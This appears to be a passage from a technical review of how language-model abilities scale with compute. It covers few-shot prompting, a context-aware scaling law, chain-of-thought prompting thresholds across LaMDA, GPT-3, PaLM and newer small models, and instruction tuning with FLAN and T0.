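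More examples did not always help. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with one example and 55.5% with 50. The test had 2,000 problems, so sampling error on the questions is far too small to explain the difference, though the choice of examples could. On LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the few-shot prompt lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the largest model scored 78.9% zero-shot, 78.1% one-shot and 79.3% few-shot. A single figure for how much compute examples are worth would hide these differences between tasks and model sizes.

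### Word in Context

With one example, GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, at every size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports accuracies from 48.6% to 50.3%. The researchers tried several other phrasings of the question without success. With 32 examples, the largest model reached 55% on the development questions, but scale apparently contributed little, since the 350-million-parameter model also reached 55.0%. On the separate test server, the largest model scored 49.4%. Wei and colleagues draw the same conclusion about scale in a footnote.

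Brown and colleagues thought the architecture might explain this. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In a bidirectional model, each token can also draw on the tokens after it, which might help on tasks that require looking back and comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size, or making bidirectional models work with few or no examples.

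PaLM, which also processes text from left to right, then passed the test without that change. Wei and colleagues report that its accuracy jumped between the 62-billion-parameter model, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 540-billion-parameter model, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3's largest model had used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and PaLM also failed at that compute. GPT-3's failure was therefore at least partly due to insufficient scale, though it had looked like a limit of the architecture.

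Architecture may still affect where the threshold lies. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6% on Word in Context after fine-tuning on the task. GPT-3, which has more than 500 times as many parameters, scored far lower. The models differed in both architecture and method of testing, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that the task itself doesn't require 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

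### Taking the examples away

In 2023, Lu and colleagues asked whether emergent abilities remain when the few-shot examples are removed. If the abilities disappeared, that would support the argument that larger models are just better at using a prompt, and that this general skill is what emerges.

When the examples are removed from GPT-3's prompt, its arithmetic still improves sharply with scale, but it mostly loses the ability to unscramble words. Without examples, accuracy on three-digit subtraction rises from 1.4% at 13 billion parameters to 48.3% at 175 billion, and on two-digit addition from 15.4% to 76.9%. Brown and colleagues note that the largest model with no examples did significantly better on arithmetic than any smaller model with many. On unscrambling, removing the examples lowers the largest model's accuracy from 67.2% to 8.3% for words with inserted symbols, and from 37.9%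 to 3.7% for words whose letters have been rotated. The researchers took this as a sign that the model really learns such tasks from the prompt, since they are artificial and unlikely to occur in the training text.

A model may fail a zero-shot test despite having the ability being tested, because no example shows what form the answer should take. On Word in Context, every size of GPT-3 scored 0% without examples. A model that always printed "yes" would have scored about 50%, so the zeros must reflect answers in the wrong form and don't measure knowledge of word meanings. They also distort GPT-3's average on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that includes Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 averaged 58.2% on the suite with no examples and 68.9% with one, and about 6 points of that 10.7-point gain come from Word in Context going from 0% to chance. Brown and colleagues themselves call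 the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not be able to tell what the task requires.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows how much a model learns from the examples. Brown and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from recognising a task already seen in training to learning a new skill at test time, and think the answer may vary by task. If the model only recognises the task, it already had the skill and the zero-shot test missed it. If it learns the task from the prompt, the ability that grew with training compute is the ability to learn. The zero-shot and few-shot curves would look the same in either case.

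Attributing a jump to in-context learning also doesn't explain why it is sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that in-context learning need not improve abruptly, whereas the 2022 definition of emergence stresses sudden jumps. Something else, such as scoring, compounding errors or gaps between the model sizes tested, would still have to turn a gradual improvement in the use of examples into a jump in accuracy.

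Some evidence suggests that a model can lose its ability to learn from examples in the prompt while it is still learning the material. The same survey describes work by Elhady and colleagues on models trained further to adapt them to a new language. When the language of the training text changed abruptly, in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within the first 2,000 training steps. The models kept learning the new language, but later emergent abilities did not appear, which Elhady and colleagues attribute to the collapse. Few-shot performance can therefore fall as training compute rises, which makes it a poor measure of what the model knows about the language.

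### A scaling law for compute and prompt length

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put training compute and the length of the prompt into one formula. They use the number of examples to vary the length. In slightly simplified notation, the predicted score is

P = [1 − exp(−A × (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B × (n/n₀)^β)] × σ(L − n)

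Here C is training compute, n is the length of the prompt in tokens and L is the context limit, the longest text the model can handle. Montgomery and colleagues fit the other six quantities, A, C₀, α, B, n₀ and β, separately for each task. The first bracket rises with compute and the second with prompt length, and both level off at 1. The last factor is a sigmoid that stays near 1 while the prompt fits and drops towards 0 once it doesn't. The paper prints the difference the other way round, as n − L, but with an ordinary rising sigmoid that would give low values to prompts that fit. The researchers multiply the factors because they regard compute and context as complementary, with extra examples helping only as far as the model can use them.

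The data come from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Meta's family of open models. Each version has six context limits, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, giving 12 checkpoints. A short round of further training on long texts produced the higher limits. The test set has 6,550 questions in arithmetic reasoning, common-sense reasoning and translation into English. Each question comes with ten different numbers of examples, from 0 to 511, for a total of 65,500 instances. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of the fit is 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation.

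The close fit depends on the penalty. Without it, the average arithmetic error rises from 0.010 to 0.029. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.136 on arithmetic with 15 examples but 0.014 with 127, because the longer prompt exceeded the model's context limit. The part of the formula that deals with length also extrapolates fairly well. When the researchers refitted the formula without prompts above 10,000 tokens, the errors on those prompts were 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006.

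For the shape of the curve in compute, the multiplication is the important choice. Hold the prompt length fixed, and the second and third factors become a constant g:

P = g × [1 − exp(−A × (C/C₀)^α)]

More examples raise g, so the score rises by the same proportion at every level of compute. This raises the ceiling but leaves the midpoint and width unchanged, as in the ceiling case of the theory. The width depends only on α. The bracket reaches 10% when A × (C/C₀)^α equals 0.105 and 90% when that term equals 2.303, a ratio of about 21.9. Since log₁₀ 21.9 is 1.34, the width is 1.34/α orders of magnitude. The fitted α is 0.26 for arithmetic, 0.40 for common sense and 0.23 for translation, so the widths are about 5.2, 3.4 and 5.8 orders of magnitude.

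These widths are extrapolated from a very narrow range of compute. The further training for longer contexts added less than 0.2% to the compute of either model, so the 12 checkpoints amount to only two levels of compute, 7.8 × 10²² and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which are a factor of two (0.29 orders of magnitude) apart. Two points can't show the shape of an S-curve. The formula also assumes that width doesn't depend on the examples, and the fit barely tests this assumption.

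The published scores allow a modest check of whether examples multiply the whole curve. If they do, the ratio of the larger model's score to the smaller model's should be the same for every number of examples. The ratios below are for the two original models, at numbers of examples where the prompts still fit.

| Examples | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
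| 1 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 15 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

With one or more examples, the ratios are nearly constant, as the formula requires. With no examples, doubling the compute did not improve arithmetic or translation, although the formula predicts that it would. The first example may therefore change the curve in a way that later examples don't.

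Even constant ratios could mean either that examples raise the ceiling or that they shift the curve to lower compute. Far below its ceiling, the compute bracket is close to a simple power of C, and multiplying a power curve by a constant has the same effect as shifting it to the left. On arithmetic, the smaller model with three examples and the larger model with one both score 0.115, so two extra examples raised the score as much as doubling compute. Only models near the top of the curve could separate the two explanations, and the best arithmetic score among the 12 checkpoints is 0.174, so these data cannot settle the question. Many of the arithmetic examples also contain worked solutions, so part of their effect may come from chain of thought.

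Montgomery and colleagues then applied the fitted law to five held-out models. The table gives the actual score minus the predicted score.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10²² | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10²² | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10²³ | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
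| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |

The paper describes this as generalisation across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the models in the table span a factor of about 83, or 1.9 orders. The prediction for Llama-2-70B, from the same family, is good. The others are harder to judge. An error of 0.06 is large on a task where the fitted models never scored above 0.174, and the law underestimated Gemma-2-2B on common sense by 26 points. Gemma comes from another developer and was trained on different data, but the formula treats all compute as equal. The formula also ignores guessing. The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so a very small model would still get some right by chance, but the formula's predicted score approaches zero as compute falls. This could help explain the underestimate for Gemma-2-2B, which has the least compute of the five.

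### Examples and newer models

The models in these experiments had to work out from the prompt what the evaluator wanted. Instruction-tuned models have been trained to do this, so examples may help them less. Montgomery and colleagues expect instruction tuning to improve zero-shot scores, and suggest that a larger A in their formula would capture this. If they are right, instruction tuning would already provide part of the benefit that examples used to give. But Montgomery and colleagues tested each held-out model only with prompts that filled its context limit, so their results don't show how much those models gained over an empty prompt.

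Qiu (2026) predicts more generally in *Context Scaling* that "some context gains should shrink as models improve". He expects better models to depend less on how well information is presented, but to benefit as much as before from information they could not otherwise have. This is a position paper without experiments, so it does not measure the size of any decline in current models.

Few-shot examples differ in whether they give the model information that the question leaves out. A capable model learns little from fifty solved additions that it couldn't get from the question "What is 48 plus 76?", so such examples should become almost useless as models get better at following plain requests. The solved lines in the modified arithmetic task should stay useful, because the model can learn the rule of adding one only from them.

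## Experiments with chain-of-thought prompting

Prompting with solved examples that gave only the answers helped little on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning steps to the examples and compared the two kinds of prompt on several model families, each in a range of sizes. Jason Wei was also first author of the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, written with Tay and others.

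The researchers wrote out eight word problems by hand, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, and used the same eight for every maths test except a multiple-choice one. The baseline prompts also contained solved examples, but these gave only the answers.

### GSM8K at each model size

The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the set of multi-step word problems.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Written steps | Difference |
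|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
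| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did slightly worse with written steps, and all five larger ones did better. The GPT-3 rows are harder to interpret. The researchers used models from OpenAI's public interface and presumed they were InstructGPT models, which are versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The three smaller ones are version 001 and the largest is version 002, so the jump from 2.4% to 46.9% may partly reflect a change in training.

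### What went wrong in small models

Wei, Wang and colleagues describe the small models' chains of thought as "fluent but illogical". Small models also often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read.

Scores on closed questions suggest that the smallest models often failed to give a usable answer when prompted to write out their steps. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 0.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, where guessing would give about 50%. The smallest LaMDA model scored 8.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, where guessing would give about 20%. A model that reasoned badly but always gave an answer should score near the guessing rate.

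GSM8K scores understate how much chain-of-thought prompting reduced small models' accuracy, because these models scored only 2% to 5% with standard prompting. On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest LaMDA model's accuracy from 46.4% to 24.9%.

Arithmetic errors were another cause of failure. The researchers used a calculator program to recompute the equations in the written steps. For UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on MAWPS, a collection of word problems, from 19.1% to 42.7%. UL2 had therefore set up many problems correctly but made arithmetic errors in solving them. The same correction raised the largest PaLM model's score only from 93.3% to 93.5%.

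Researchers read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from 4 feet of wire, the model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM converted the feet to inches first and answered 8. The larger model fixed a substantial share of the errors in every category, so no single skill explains the improvement.

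### Harder problems gained more

MAWPS has subsets of different difficulty. The problems in SingleOp need one operation and those in MultiArith need several.

| Model | SingleOp, answers only | SingleOp, steps | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 68B | 36.5 | 40.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 | 76.2 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 | 88.8 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
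| PaLM 8B | 41.8 | 46.6 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

The largest models may have gained little on SingleOp because they had little left to gain. The 68-billion-parameter LaMDA had more room to improve, since it got nearly two-thirds of the one-step problems wrong without written steps, but the steps added only 4 points, compared with 24 on MultiArith.

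The MultiArith results also show that the scale at which chain of thought begins to help depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost accuracy on GSM8K but nearly quadrupled its score on MultiArith. On Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, its score rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

A toy task shows the effect of chain length more directly. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The table shows PaLM's accuracy. Scores for two-word names with chain-of-thought prompting are rounded down to whole numbers. All the examples in the prompt had two-word names.

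| Parameters | Two words, answers only | Two words, steps | Three words, steps | Four words, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.6 | 18 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 62 billion | 6.8 | 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 billion | 7.6 | 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

Accuracy hardly changes with model size when models answer directly, but it rises with size when they write out the steps. The rise starts at a larger size for longer names, as the q^k model of compounding errors predicts. However, accuracy falls more steeply with name length than that model predicts. If each word were an independent step, the 62-billion-parameter model's 85% accuracy on two words would imply about 72% on four, but it scored 13.4%. Longer names also test whether a model can extend a pattern beyond the examples, which may explain the rest of the drop.

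*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) introduced BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models, answering directly, had failed to beat the average human rater. When prompted to write out their reasoning, PaLM beat the human average on 10 of the tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, beat it on 17. On several tasks where accuracy had stayed flat with scale under direct prompting, it rose with scale once the models wrote out their reasoning. Because the benchmark includes only tasks on which direct prompting had done badly, these counts probably overstate how much chain-of-thought prompting helps on an ordinary task.

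### What the steps contribute, and who writes them

Written steps might help for reasons unrelated to their content, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested three alternatives to written steps on LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with steps. The model scored 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots before answering, and 5.4% when prompted to write only an equation first. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the benefit doesn't come from the reasoning text merely reminding the model of relevant facts.

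The dots added forward passes but could not record intermediate results, so their failure fits the theory that written steps help by letting a model store a result and read it back. It is weaker evidence of what dots could do in a model trained to use them, since the researchers changed only the prompt.

The benefit of writing only an equation depends on how hard the problem is. On the easier word problems of MAWPS, it raised LaMDA's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, while writing full sentences raised it to 57.9%. The researchers think GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step.

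The way the examples are written also affects the score. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, which gave 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, while a deliberately terse version gave 11.1%. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, one writer's prompt gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%. In preliminary tests on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. A compute threshold measured with chain-of-thought prompting therefore applies to the particular prompts used, not to the method in general.

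### The thresholds compiled in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues listed the scale at which each of several prompting techniques had first brought a benefit. The list includes these variants of written reasoning:

| Technique | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought on maths word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA 68B |
| Self-consistency: sample many chains and take the most common answer | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA 68B |
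| Chain of thought on StrategyQA | 2.9 × 10²³ | PaLM 62B |
| Chain of thought in several languages | 2.9 × 10²³ | PaLM 62B |
| Zero-shot chain of thought: add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 175B |
| Least-to-most: break the problem into easier parts and solve them in order | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 175B |
| Explanations placed after the answers in the examples | 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher 280B |

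The seven figures are the compute of only four models, each the smallest in its series for which someone had reported a benefit. That all seven lie within a factor of four is therefore limited evidence of a common scale at which written reasoning starts to work.

The GSM8K results allow an estimate of the gap below three of these models. For the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA, the survey gives 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. According to the survey, all PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM should be about 8/62 of the 62-billion-parameter model's, or 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The GPT-3 figures depend on the assumption that the models had the sizes the researchers presumed and the same compute as the original GPT-3.

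| Family | Largest model that lost accuracy (FLOP) | Smallest model that gained (FLOP) | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 19 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 26 | 1.4 |
| PaLM | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 8 | 0.9 |

Gaps like these are the source of the round estimate of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP for the compute at which chain of thought starts to work. The last failures are near the lower end of that range, and the first successes are a little above the upper end. The range spans a factor of ten because of how the models were spaced, so it doesn't measure the width of a transition.

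The compute threshold also varies by model family and task. On StrategyQA, writing out steps raised the score of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA from 59.6% to 62.2%, at less than half the compute listed in the survey. The same method lowered GPT-3's score from 65.9% to 65.4%, even though GPT-3 had more than twice LaMDA's compute.

Results across model sizes suggest that accuracy rises gradually with compute rather than in a sudden jump. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's GSM8K accuracy rose by about 29 points per order of magnitude of compute between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and at the same rate between 62 and 540 billion. If the ceiling is near 100%, the transition from 10% to 90% accuracy must span more than 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute, because the 62-billion-parameter model was already above 10% and the largest was still far below 90%. With direct prompting, PaLM's accuracy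 had barely begun to rise, so we can't tell from these data whether chain-of-thought prompting made the transition wider or narrower.

### Parameters and compute

The best-known version of the threshold is stated in parameters. Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote that chain of thought helps only in models of around 100 billion parameters, even though PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives a typical figure of at least 100 billion for models that learn the method from a prompt.

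Even among older models, size did not reliably predict whether chain of thought would help. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that it failed in OPT and BLOOM, two open models with about 175 billion parameters each, but helped UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex. The survey counts a model as failing if it does worse with steps than with direct answers, or worse than smaller fine-tuned models. It mentions a popular theory that code in the training text teaches models to reason in steps, but notes that this needs more testing.

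The parameter rule does not hold for current small models. Srivastava, Cao and Wang tested 72 small models in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 70.0% on GSM8K. PaLM, which has 360 times as many parameters, scored 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting in 2022.

This doesn't refute a threshold in compute, because small models now train on far more text. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has about 1.3 billion parameters outside its embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers and involves almost no arithmetic. With 18 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives

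6 × 1.3 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The Qwen model took about as much compute to train as LaMDA 68B. It has about a fiftieth of the parameters but was trained on more than fifty times as much text.

The token count is the least certain part of this estimate. Srivastava and colleagues give 18 trillion tokens as the size of Qwen2.5's training data when discussing the 7-billion-parameter model, and smaller models in the series may have seen less. There is some support for using the same count for the small models. Montgomery and colleagues, in their work on prompt length, estimate the compute of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is consistent with 18 trillion tokens if about 0.35 billion of its parameters lie outside the embedding table. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model had seen half as much text, its compute would be 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is still between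 the compute of the largest LaMDA model that failed and that of the smallest that succeeded.

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is harder to reconcile with a fixed compute threshold. It scored 46.8% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about the same compute, scored 4.1% with written steps. A newer model can therefore score much higher than an older one at equal compute. Srivastava and colleagues attribute a similar difference between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (92%) and Mistral (55%) to the amount of training text and to later training on instructions and rewarded answers. Some of the gain may also come from sources that 6ND leaves out, such as training text written by larger models, or from GSM8K questions that leaked into the training data.

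These scores don't measure how much writing out the steps helps. Plain prompts matched or beat chain-of-thought prompts in the same experiments, but the plain prompts also let models write out steps, and the researchers suggest that recent models do so without being asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that the model size needed for chain of thought keeps falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models for it.

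In experiments, small current models are much more accurate when they write out steps than when they answer directly. *Token Signature* (2025) reports that few-shot chain of thought added 67 points on GSM8K and 72 on MultiArith for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In the 2022 tests across model sizes, models that small lost accuracy when they wrote out steps.

Refuting a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP would require a model trained with clearly less compute that still gains from chain-of-thought prompting. The 2022 experiments on models of increasing size include a few candidates on easier tasks. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA rose from 49.3% to 57.5% on Sports Understanding, and it was trained with less compute than the 8-billion-parameter model, which used 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Guessing would score about 50%, so the gain is modest, but it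 counts against a single threshold, as does the result on eight-digit addition.

### Whether direct answers catch up

If written steps only uncover what a model could already do in one pass, direct answers should eventually reach the same accuracy. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers in instruction-tuned models, blocking written working in the direct condition. On GSM8K, direct answers were limited to 32 tokens and step-by-step answers to 2,048. A model can still fit a short calculation into 32 tokens, so the direct scores may slightly overstate what the models can do in one pass.

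With direct answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 23.1% on GSM8K and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 39.9%. With chain-of-thought prompting, they scored 91.1% and 93.8%. The gap between the two methods shrank from 68 to 54 points with model size, mainly because the chain-of-thought scores had little room left to rise. Results from two sizes can't show whether direct-answer scores will catch up in larger models or level off well below the chain-of-thought scores.

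Accuracy on direct answers fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly constant, which fits the theory of serial computation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Models trained to answer directly did poorly from three-digit by three-digit problems onwards and failed completely on larger ones, while models trained to write steps had nearly perfect accuracy.

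Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, offer some evidence for the opposite view. They first copied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token, from a chain of thought into the direct prompt and recorded which ones produced the right answer. For each question, they used the successful and failed states to calculate a direction, then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state towards it once, before the model wrote anything. This raised the average direct accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. With chain of thought, the model reached 69% and used ten times as many tokens.

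So the model did not need the full written chain to produce the answer. But the states come from a chain that the model has already written. The direction may carry results from that chain, which means the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found these answers from the question alone. Sorting the states into successes and failures also requires the correct answer, so an evaluator couldn't use the technique on a problem with an unknown answer.

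### A control experiment with images

In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues tested how written steps affect smaller and larger models that take both images and text. They compared 19 models from four families on eight benchmarks, looking for inverse scaling, in which a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family. With direct prompting they found 375 cases, each consisting of one type of question and one pair of models, in which the smaller model had a net lead of at least five questions.

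They then retested both models in every case, this time instructing them to think step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model now led by at least five in 101. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that they had previously got wrong and the smaller models had got right.

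This reversal came partly from the smaller models getting worse. Their accuracy fell in 251 of the 375 cases, with a mean change of −3.9 points, compared with +5.2 points for the larger models. On its face, this resembles the 2022 finding that writing out reasoning steps lowers accuracy in small models and raises it in large ones.

The way the researchers selected the cases weakens that comparison. They kept only cases in which the smaller model had done better under direct prompting, and some of those leads must have been luck, so any new prompt would tend to lower the smaller model's score and raise the larger one's. Testing all 375 cases with a second direct prompt would have shown how much of the change was due to selection. They did rerun the direct test on six of the strongest cases with the answer options in a different order, and the smaller model kept its lead every time.

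The cases also overlap, because the same model can appear in several pairs. "Smaller" is relative, since the smaller model in a pair can have 38 billion parameters. The result compares the benefit within a model family and gives no threshold in parameters or compute.

Chain-of-thought prompting made the most difference on questions that required knowledge and reasoning. With it, only 7.6% of the smaller models' leads remained on the test questions of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems, compared with 42.1% on BLINK, which tests visual perception with tasks such as finding the missing piece of a picture. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning in text helps less when the difficulty lies in seeing what the image contains, though they did not test this explanation.

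### Tasks where steps bring little or do harm

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. According to Kurtulush's summary, such questions account for 95% of the total gain on MMLU.

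His own results follow the same division. The table shows how many percentage points scores changed when the models wrote out steps. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HumanEval tests writing short Python functions.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
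| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Kurtulush reads the programming row as a transition that depends on model size. The direct scores make this doubtful, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 74.4% and the 32-billion-parameter version only 62.2%. A larger model from the same family should not be that much worse at writing short functions, so the way each model laid out its code, or the 256-token limit on direct answers, may have affected the result. HumanEval also has only 164 problems.

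On some tasks, written steps lower the scores of large models too. In 2022, GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) studied tasks in which a model has to work out a pattern from examples in the prompt. On one of them, written steps lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 91.9% to 81.7%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 68.4% to 60.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B's from 84.4% to 81.7%. In Google's Gemma2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 6 points and the 27-billion-parameter model lost 7, the reverse of the 2022 pattern.

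Prompted reasoning also works poorly in open-ended conversation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did worse on chat benchmarks when prompted to plan before responding. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to think first did better than Llama with or without that prompt. In *SciVideoBench* (2025), which tests questions about scientific videos, written steps consistently helped with calculations, but the models that gained on conceptual and hypothetical questions were almost all proprietary.

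## Instruction tuning and training on written reasoning

Instruction tuning can help large models and harm small ones. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case with FLAN, its instruction-tuned version of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

### FLAN and the harm to small models

The researchers collected 62 datasets, sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, and tested FLAN only on clusters left out of its training. Without solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the largest GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the prompt wording that had done best on development questions.

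"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" studied the effect of size by tuning five models, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks. The models were then tested on common sense, factual questions, and whether one sentence implies another, none of which was in the tuning data. Tuning lowered accuracy in the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it in the two larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues put the training compute of the largest model that got worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of the smallest model that improved at 1.3 × 10²³, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

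Instruction tuning adds very little to a model's training compute. FLAN's 30,000 tuning steps of 8,192 tokens each come to about 250 million tokens, which adds less than 0.1% to the training compute of the 68-billion-parameter model.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Learning 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, so it does worse on anything else. A large model may also give up some capacity, but learn to follow instructions and have enough left to apply that skill to new tasks. A control experiment supports the part about instructions. Models trained on the same tasks without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, did substantially worse on unseen tasks. Tuning also helped little where instructions were redundant. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which ask the model to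 finish a sentence.

### Smaller models that gained

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that matched or beat the largest GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved with tuning, whereas FLAN's method had made an 8-billion-parameter model worse.

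T0's developers name two differences that might explain this. The first is T0's starting model, T5, which has an encoder that reads the question in both directions and a decoder that writes the answer. T5 was pretrained mainly to fill in hidden stretches of text (masked language modelling), while LaMDA was pretrained only to predict the next token. The second is the prompts, which 36 contributors wrote in varied styles. For the 11-billion-parameter model, raising the average number of prompts per dataset from 1 to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11 unseen datasets.

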